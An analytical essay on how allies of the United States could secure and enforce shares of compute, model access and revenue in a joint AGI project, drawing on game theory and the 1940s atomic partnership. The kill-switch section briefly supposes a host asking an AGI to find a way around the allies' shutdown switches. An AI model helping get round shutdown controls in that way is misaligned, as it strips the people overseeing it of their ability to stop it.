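If Redwood is right, computing could be scarce even while AI is cheap. Employers who can replace $100 of labour with $3 of computing will all want as much computing as they can get. A guaranteed quota would then be worth much more to the ally than its market price, particularly if suppliers were sold out.

### Who has the chips

The United States has far more computing power than its allies, according to both the OECD.AI article and the database that Abecassis and colleagues used. In the database, which covers known clusters, the ratio is about fourteen to one. Both counts are rough, and neither shows how much of the computing power in its own country an allied government could use in a crisis, because an American company may own the data centre in Canada or Japan.

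The totals in that database are also too low for 2026. According to *Publications*, Epoch AI's list of its recent findings, Broadcom shipped TPUs (the accelerators it makes for Google) equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly twice the American total in the database and about 25 times the total for the other G7 countries. The ratio between the countries may be less out of date than the totals, but it is still only a rough guide.

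Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site doesn't show how much capacity China has in total, but if the gap is similar elsewhere, the United States doesn't need its allies' data centres to stay ahead of China in computing, and the allies would have to bargain with something else.

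It is unclear whether chips will stay scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In November Epoch reported that capacity for running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. In an October article, Epoch suggested that the data centres companies are building could support more agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them. If there isn't, an ally could buy the hours it wants, provided the seller also lets it use a good model.

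### How far behind the open models are

An ally has less reason to pay for the best model if it can soon download one that is nearly as good. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January; its earlier estimate was three months. It measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

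In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

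Open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt on the network that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open. An ally could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude Opus run, but the extra runs would help only with steps that DeepSeek could sometimes complete. On this network, DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was new.

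Other measurements give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on tests in five subjects, while AISI's separate cyber tasks placed it five months behind. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture being assembled.

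The post *How far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones that developers can't train on. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. It also cautioned that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are.

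Sources disagree on whether the gap between closed and open models is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the top closed model's lead over the top open one had grown from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, but open models could take much longer than that to reach 60. AISI likewise warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

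The lag between closed and open models limits what a delayed access right is worth. If open models are four months behind, an ally that gets each new closed model after 90 days is only about a month ahead of anyone with enough chips and an internet connection. A six-month delay would make the right almost worthless for ordinary work. If the lag is eight months, the ally would be about five months ahead with the 90-day delay and two months ahead with the six-month delay.

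These estimates cover only models that companies have released. An ally can't compare its own models with one that the host keeps secret, and developers of open models can't learn from that model's answers. Those developers could also stop publishing their weights. An ally that relied on open models would be exposed to decisions in Beijing as well as Washington, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese.

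### What a delay costs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. If the ally's model is D months behind the host's and the length doubles every T months, the ally's model can manage this fraction of the host's task length:

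2^(−D/T)

If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, a three-month delay leaves the ally with a model that can do tasks about 59 percent as long as the host's can. A year's delay reduces that to 12.5 percent. When the host's model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the ally's can do tasks of about 24 hours with a three-month delay and five hours with a year's delay. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about three months, for the period since 2024, to about seven months, for 2019 to 2025.

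| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79 percent | 84 percent | 91 percent |
| 3 months | 50 percent | 59 percent | 74 percent |
| 6 months | 25 percent | 35 percent | 55 percent |
| 12 months | 6 percent | 12.5 percent | 30 percent |

The trend is hard to check for the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that length by spring 2026.

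The length of the tasks a model can complete is also an imperfect measure of its value. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes needs only short tasks, so a model that can work for a week adds little. Managers can divide many long projects into shorter pieces, in which case an ally whose model can complete 24-hour tasks could do most of what the host does with a model that can complete 40-hour ones. And a model that succeeds only half the time is far too unreliable to run a power station.

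Suppose, for illustration, that value is proportional to task length raised to a power a. After a year's delay, the ally would keep 0.125ᵃ of the value. If a is 0.2, as it might be for a hospital, the ally keeps 66 percent. If a is 2, as it might be in a contest between attackers and defenders, it keeps less than 2 percent. The same delay could therefore be a minor problem for a health ministry but a disaster for a defence ministry, so the ally should use its place in the queue for the work where a is highest.

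Even the newest models may not be reliable enough for some jobs. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. For jobs like these, getting the newest model three months early would not have helped much. Early access could matter a great deal once a model meets the standard, because the first employer to have that model could expand before its competitors.

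### AI that speeds up AI research

Lead time would be more valuable if AI began to speed up AI research, because the leader could use its head start to extend its lead. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

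The share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If the 26 percent represents researchers' time and Claude does its part instantly, the other 74 percent still takes as long as before, so the whole project runs at most 35 percent faster. In October, Epoch answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research and development.

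*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a stronger effect, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and training compute. Neither company's figures show this, because faster progress could easily come from the very rapid growth in their outside inputs. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

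Automating all of the research might not be enough to make acceleration self-sustaining if, in Bostrom's terms, the difficulty of improving the system rises faster than the effort applied to it. Suppose that making an AI twice as good increases the research effort it can supply by 40 percent, but the next doubling takes 60 percent more effort. Each doubling then takes 1.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.14, times as long as the last, and progress slows even though no people are involved. If the two percentages are swapped, each doubling takes 0.875 times as long as the last, so a first doubling of four months would be followed by one of three and a half months and another of about three.

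In the second case, the table of delays would soon be out of date. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a three-month delay would leave the ally with 35 percent of the host's task length instead of 59 percent. A delay capped at a fraction of the time between models would also shrink, but the host would be giving up the most just when its lead was growing.

### What would favour each view

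| Observation | What would be scarce | What the ally should want most |
|---|---|---|
| Older models match newer ones when they have ten times the computing, and chips remain sold out | Computing power | Compute hours |
| Extra computing does little for older models, and open models fall a year or more behind | The best model | A high access tier or a copy of the weights |
| Doubling times shorten while spending on chips and researchers stays flat | Lead time | Early access and limits on what the host may do with its lead |
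| Open models catch up within weeks, and data centres have idle chips | None of the three | Little from the project, since it could get similar services elsewhere |

More than one of these could be true, and which ones are true could differ by field. The Erdős results fit the first row for problems that Astra solves on some attempts, and the second row for problems that only Astra solved.

A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between the first two views. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts. Doing this with several generations of models would show how much extra computing is needed to make up for being a generation behind. Before negotiating, an ally could run the same experiment on its own work, giving 200 typical tasks from its ministries to the newest model and to a year-old model with ten times the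 budget. If the older model did almost as well, the ally could safely accept a lower access tier in exchange for more hours.

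## Whether the host would honour a share

Accepting a lower tier in exchange for more hours is worthwhile only if the host provides the hours. The ally would supply money, machines and engineers in the years before AGI, but would get most of its return afterwards, when the host might no longer need its help.

### Why promises fail when power shifts

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two parties can see an agreement that would leave both better off, but one can't convince the other that it will keep its side later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the idea to explain why states sometimes fight even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

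Powell also argues that disputes over indivisible things are really disputes about commitment. Suppose two states want a territory that nobody can split. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, but the war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting gives each state 40 percent of the value on average, while tossing a coin would give each 50 percent. Both should prefer the coin, and they fight only if neither trusts the loser to accept the result. He compares this to arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but pointless if the losing side can ignore the ruling.

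On this view, Fearon's lottery would fail for an AGI project mainly because, if the United States lost the draw, it would still have the machines. Changing the unit of entitlement doesn't help much either. Even if the share were set in dollars, which are perfectly divisible, an ally would still have to trust the host to pay.

Powell's general condition concerns parties that divide benefits arriving over several years and can't bind themselves in advance, for instance because one Congress can't bind the next. One of them is about to become much stronger. To keep the other's cooperation, it can offer everything available now, plus whatever part of the future benefits it couldn't simply take for itself. If later benefits count as much as present ones, no agreement is possible when:

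what the host can secure later + what the allies can secure now > total benefits

Suppose an AGI project produces benefits worth 10 before AGI and 100 afterwards, and the host could secure 99 of the later 100 whether or not its allies agreed. The most it could credibly offer them is 11, made up of the 10 from before AGI and the remaining 1 from afterwards. If they could get 12 by building something of their own, they would refuse, even though the project would have produced 110. If the host could secure only 95, it could offer up to 15, and the allies would join.

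Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that accounts like Powell's don't explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. Leaving an AGI project raises a similar doubt, since an ally that walks out still faces a stronger host later. Leaving makes sense only if the ally can use its resources to become stronger itself or to slow the host down.

### A two-period example

Suppose that before AGI arrives, the example ally supplies lithography machines, electricity and engineers. These cost the ally $5 billion and are worth $40 billion to the host. After AGI arrives, the host owes the ally $8.3 billion. If the host pays, the ally gains $3.3 billion and the host gains $31.7 billion. If the ally expects the host not to pay, it contributes nothing and neither side gains.

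Once the host has the ally's contribution, that contribution gives it no reason to pay, because it keeps the machines either way. The host has to consider only what breaking the promise would cost from then on. Let V be the value of the inputs that the ally could still withhold, and R everything else the host would lose, such as trade, military bases and the trust of other countries. The host keeps its promise as long as:

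V + R ≥ the ally's share

If R is $2 billion, the promise fails when V falls below $6.3 billion, which happens once AGI lets the host replace about 84 percent of what the ally used to supply. The table extends the second period over several years. V is assumed to start at $40 billion a year and halve every year after AGI arrives. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Years after AGI | Inputs the ally can withhold (V) | Cost of breaking the promise (V + R) | Ally's share if profits stay the same | Ally's share if profits double every year |
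|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 42 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 8.3 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8.3 | 66.4 |

If profits are steady, the host's promise to share them fails after about 32 months. If profits double every year, it fails after about 15 months, because the host has more to gain by keeping the money. The ally may therefore lose its share sooner if the project is more successful.

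For a constant share, and with H as the time in which V halves, the promise lasts for:

H × log₂(V₀ ÷ (share − R))

Here V₀ is the value of V when AGI arrives. If the ally doubled its contribution to $80 billion, the host would keep its promise for only 12 months longer. Raising R from $2 billion to $6 billion would add about 17 months. If R were at least $8.3 billion, the host would never have a reason to stop paying. An ally should therefore look for penalties that will still hurt the host after AGI arrives.

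It could also ask for less. In this example, a share of $2 billion a year would be safe indefinitely because R alone would cover it. William MacAskill suggests in his proposal for Forethought that allies' threats might not need to be very credible if their demands leave the United States in control of most things.

### The atomic partnership

Britain had a share in the American-led project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and in August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool the two countries' work. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) says that duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources, and that the United States was therefore bearing far more of the expense. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without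 the other's consent.

Britain's claim on the results was much vaguer. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, scientists working on the same problems were to exchange information fully, but information about building and running large plants would need separate arrangements. The president would set the terms on which Britain received any commercial benefits after the war. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered fair, which in effect let the host decide what Britain's share was worth after the work was done.

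In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. When Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

In November 1945 Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then decided to build large reactors to produce plutonium and wanted American help with the designs. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that his country had given up its own projects during the war and was entitled to the information. He complained that the Americans were keen to cooperate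 on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less keen when Britain stood to benefit.

Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Yet members of Congress didn't know what Roosevelt had promised. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official American history, reports that they first learned in May 1947 that Britain had a veto over the use of the bomb. Two senior senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged.

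During the war, the allies allocated all their available uranium to the United States, according to the archive History Commons. In July 1946, the United States and Britain agreed to split new supplies of ore equally for the time being. The most important source was the Belgian Congo. Britain had barely started its own programme, so its half piled up unused, while the American plants didn't have enough ore to run at capacity.

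Hickenlooper and Vandenberg wanted Britain to give up its Congo ore in return for American financial aid. The State Department rejected the idea because a public outcry over such a trade might have wrecked the aid and the uranium talks. Britain was in a strong position on uranium because it had ore in stock and influence in Belgium and in South Africa, which American officials expected to become the main supplier.

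Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, described the settlement of January 1948 to a congressional committee. The British negotiators had arrived under orders not to ship any of their stockpile of about 3,200 tons. Halfway through the talks they went home to consult their superiors, and they came back ready to give way. The United States would get the Congo's entire production for two years and much of the British stockpile, and Britain would lose its veto over the bomb. In return, the three countries would exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety and the design of some power reactors. Lovett told the committee that the terms seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". The settlement was an informal arrangement, so the Senate didn't have to approve it.

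### Why Britain could still bargain over ore

Britain could threaten to keep the next shipment of uranium ore, because a plant uses up its ore and needs more the following year, but it couldn't take back what its scientists had already taught the Americans. New research still gave Britain some leverage, since Vannevar Bush, a leading American science adviser, pointed out that his colleagues needed to know what the British and Canadians were doing. That leverage was limited, though, because the United States already knew how to build a bomb.

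The McMahon Act restricted what Americans could tell foreigners, but it didn't stop the government from buying or dividing uranium. An American negotiator could therefore make a firm offer of ore, while any offer of information depended on how lawyers interpreted the Act.

Britain nevertheless got little for its ore, partly because it badly needed American economic aid. Lovett warned the British in December 1947 that Congress might intervene if the talks failed. The negotiators also discussed ore and information in separate groups, so Britain never made shipments conditional on receiving particular designs. An ally that controls one scarce input can still be in a weak bargaining position if it depends on the host for several other things.

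The ore would also have become less valuable over time. In 1953 the Congo still supplied the United States with 1,600 tons, more than any other source, but the Americans were finding more uranium at home, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*.

An AGI project would need both kinds of contribution. Methods for training models resemble the scientific knowledge, because the host keeps them once an ally's engineers have explained them. Electricity, new chips and lithography machines resemble the ore. MacAskill lists threats allies could make, including cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment, banning their citizens from American AI projects and closing their markets to American AI. The Netherlands could stop shipping lithography machines, but those already in American factories would keep working for some time. An ally should be slow to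 give away knowledge and spread out deliveries of everything else.

Britain waited twelve years, until 1958, for the United States to resume full nuclear cooperation. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and so had something to offer again. An ally in an AGI project might fall permanently behind in much less time.

The atomic case is weaker evidence about how a host would treat a published treaty with exact percentages. The wartime promises were secret and vague, and the legislature that ended the sharing didn't know about them. An AGI agreement could avoid all three problems. But even a ratified promise wouldn't be completely safe, because under American law a later act of Congress can override a treaty.

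### Data centres on allied soil

MacAskill's draft for Forethought would put half of the project's computing in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States broke the agreement, the allies would still have the chips on their own territory. If half of the example project's million accelerators were divided equally among eight allies, each would have 62,500, nearly twice the 33,200 that the example ally could claim as compute hours.

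An ally could seize the chips too, and stop contributing, if it fell out with the project or elected a new government. At $50,000 each, 62,500 accelerators are worth about $3.1 billion. The host therefore can't be sure its allies will keep their commitments either, and it might reasonably agree to put chips abroad only if it held something the ally valued in return. The arrangement would be most stable if neither side could gain much by acting first.

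To run an AGI on its chips, the ally would also need the weights. MacAskill would distribute parts of the encrypted weights among the founders, so an ally would need the agreement of others to run a model even in its own building. Without that agreement, the ally could deprive the host of the chips but could use them only with open models.

The protection would also weaken with time. If the United States broke the agreement and doubled the number of chips on its own territory every year, the allies' part of the combined total would fall from a half to a third after one year and a fifth after two. AGI might speed up the doubling by designing chips and running factories. Allied data centres would therefore be most useful in the first months after the agreement was broken.

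### Kill switches

MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres, to prevent the United States from taking full control of the machines once the project has created AGI.

A kill switch increases R in the two-period example. Suppose the host thinks that if it refuses to pay the ally's $8.3 billion, there is a 10 percent chance that the ally will shut the project down for a year. A shutdown would cost the project its annual profit of $100 billion, so the expected loss from refusing is $10 billion. This is more than the payment, so the host should pay.

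However, a kill switch only lets the ally stop other people from using the model. It doesn't give the ally any tokens, so a hospital that has lost access would still be without it. Using the switch would also hurt the other seven allies, who might still be receiving their shares, so the host may doubt that the ally would use it over a missed delivery.

The threat would be more believable if it were smaller. Each ally might, for instance, be able to switch off twice as many accelerators as its share entitles it to. The example ally could then disable 66,400, which would hurt the host without ruining everyone else. The host would know that the ally could use the switch over an ordinary dispute.

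MacAskill doesn't specify whether one government could shut the project down alone. If each of the eight allies had an independent 1 percent chance every year of doing so by mistake, or because an intruder had gained control of its switch, the chance of at least one false shutdown a year would be about 8 percent. Requiring two allies to act together would reduce this to about 0.3 percent, and would force an ally with a private grievance to find a partner.

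A shutdown switch that still works after the host breaks with the other members would be difficult to build. If the switch works by sending a signal to stop, soldiers in control of the data centre can cut the cable. Chips that stop unless enough members regularly give them permission to continue would be safer. Even then, the host could secretly build another data centre without switches, copy the weights to it, and perhaps ask the AGI to find a way around the switches in the old one. A shutdown also can't undo anything the host has already done with the model, such as designing weapons.

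### Paying in instalments

The ally could reduce its risk by delivering its contribution in instalments, each conditional on receiving something in return. If it delivers $5 billion worth of inputs at the start of the year, it could lose all of them. Delivering a twelfth every month in exchange for about 24 million compute hours would put only about $417 million at risk at a time.

Britain could have offered its Congo uranium one shipment at a time, each in return for a specified set of reactor designs. The McMahon Act might have prevented the Americans from accepting, but Britain would have found that out before giving up two years' supply.

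Instalments work best when neither side knows which will be the last. If the host knew that the ally's final delivery was in December, it would have no reason to provide its own instalment afterwards. The ally would expect this and hold back in December, so the host would have less reason to provide its instalment in November, and the arrangement could unravel month by month. The uncertain arrival date of AGI helps by making the last instalment hard to predict.

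But instalments mainly protect what the ally puts in. If AGI suddenly makes the ally's inputs unnecessary, the ally loses one month's contribution and its entire claim on what comes later, which was probably its reason for joining. It could reduce that loss by taking more of its share early. For example, it might ask for 15 percent of the compute hours before AGI and 4 percent afterwards, instead of 8.3 percent throughout. It could spend the extra hours on work whose results it would keep, such as repairs to its power grid.

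### How easily the host could withdraw each unit

The six units differ in how much the host would have to do to withdraw them and how soon the ally would find out. The ranking runs from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

| Rank | Unit | How the host could withdraw it | When the ally would notice an open refusal | When the ally would notice gradual cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access tier | Change a setting | At once | After weeks or months of comparison tests |
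| 2 | Priority | Delay the ally's turn | On the promised date | Perhaps never, if the host hides its own first use |
| 3 | Inference quota | Stop answering requests | At once | After weeks, if a smaller model supplies the tokens |
| 4 | Compute hours | Block the ally's jobs or enlarge the set-aside | At once | At the next audit of usage records |
| 5 | Revenue | Withhold a payment or move profit to another company | On the payment date | After years, if at all |
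| 6 | Copy of the weights | Stop sending updates, or let the key to a sealed copy expire | When the next version or key fails to arrive | After months of comparison with the host's version |

The differences among the first four are small because the host could withdraw any of them within hours. Compute hours rank below inference quotas because the chips might be on the ally's territory. The host can't easily recover money it has already paid, unless the ally keeps it in American banks, where Washington could freeze it. The ranking for weights assumes a full copy, and a sealed copy that needs a new key each day would rank near the top.

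Late discovery is especially dangerous because the ally's bargaining power falls over time. Suppose the host in the two-period example starts cheating two years after AGI arrives. Breaking the promise openly would then cost it $12 billion a year, so a threat to withhold inputs would probably make it stop. If the ally discovers the cheating a year later, the host would lose only $7 billion a year, which is less than the share. The ally should therefore spend the most on auditing priority and revenue, where cheating is hardest to see. Regular tests would reveal most problems with access tiers and inference quotas.

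### The host's side

The host would have good reasons to keep its word. MacAskill expects an international project to bring the United States money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and to help it recruit Americans reluctant to work for a purely national project. Some of these people might leave if Washington took over.

Allies could also deter cheating by acting together. Suppose there are four allies like the one in the example, and all of them would stop cooperating if the host cheated any one of them. Three years after AGI, cheating one ally would save the host $8.3 billion but cost it $20 billion in lost inputs, plus R. The host would therefore pay, even though each ally alone would be too weak to make it do so. But if it stopped paying all four, it would save $33.2 billion and lose only $28 billion. Solidarity can therefore stop the host from cheating allies one at a time,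 but not from cheating them all once it no longer needs the group.

The United States also has a better record than the atomic case alone suggests. It has supplied Britain with missiles for more than sixty years, and Australia received its guaranteed share of the military satellites. But neither arrangement tested the United States in the way the two-period example describes, because neither gave it so large a lead that it no longer needed allies.

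A host would still need some power to suspend an ally's access. In 1947 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed building atomic plants in Britain because the plants would be closer to a potential enemy and would need stocks of uranium there. Leaks were also a real danger. That November, American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington to agree on which atomic secrets they could publish. Hewlett and Duncan note that the British delegation included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. If an AGI project discovered that someone like Fuchs had access to its model through an allied ministry, waiting for a vote to suspend that access could endanger every member.

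The June 2026 order shows how broadly Washington might use such a power. An agreement could limit that power by letting the host suspend an ally's access immediately but not cancel its share. The example ally would lose about 24 million compute hours in a 30-day suspension, and the host would have to return them later from its own allocation. During the suspension, the hours would go to other allies, so that the host couldn't gain computing time by inventing a security problem.

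Giving back the lost hours would do little to make up for a suspension if the host had gained a decisive advantage during it. The agreement should therefore end every suspension after a fixed period unless a majority of the other members votes to extend it. If the concern is a particular person or agency, the host should suspend only that user and let the country's other users keep working.
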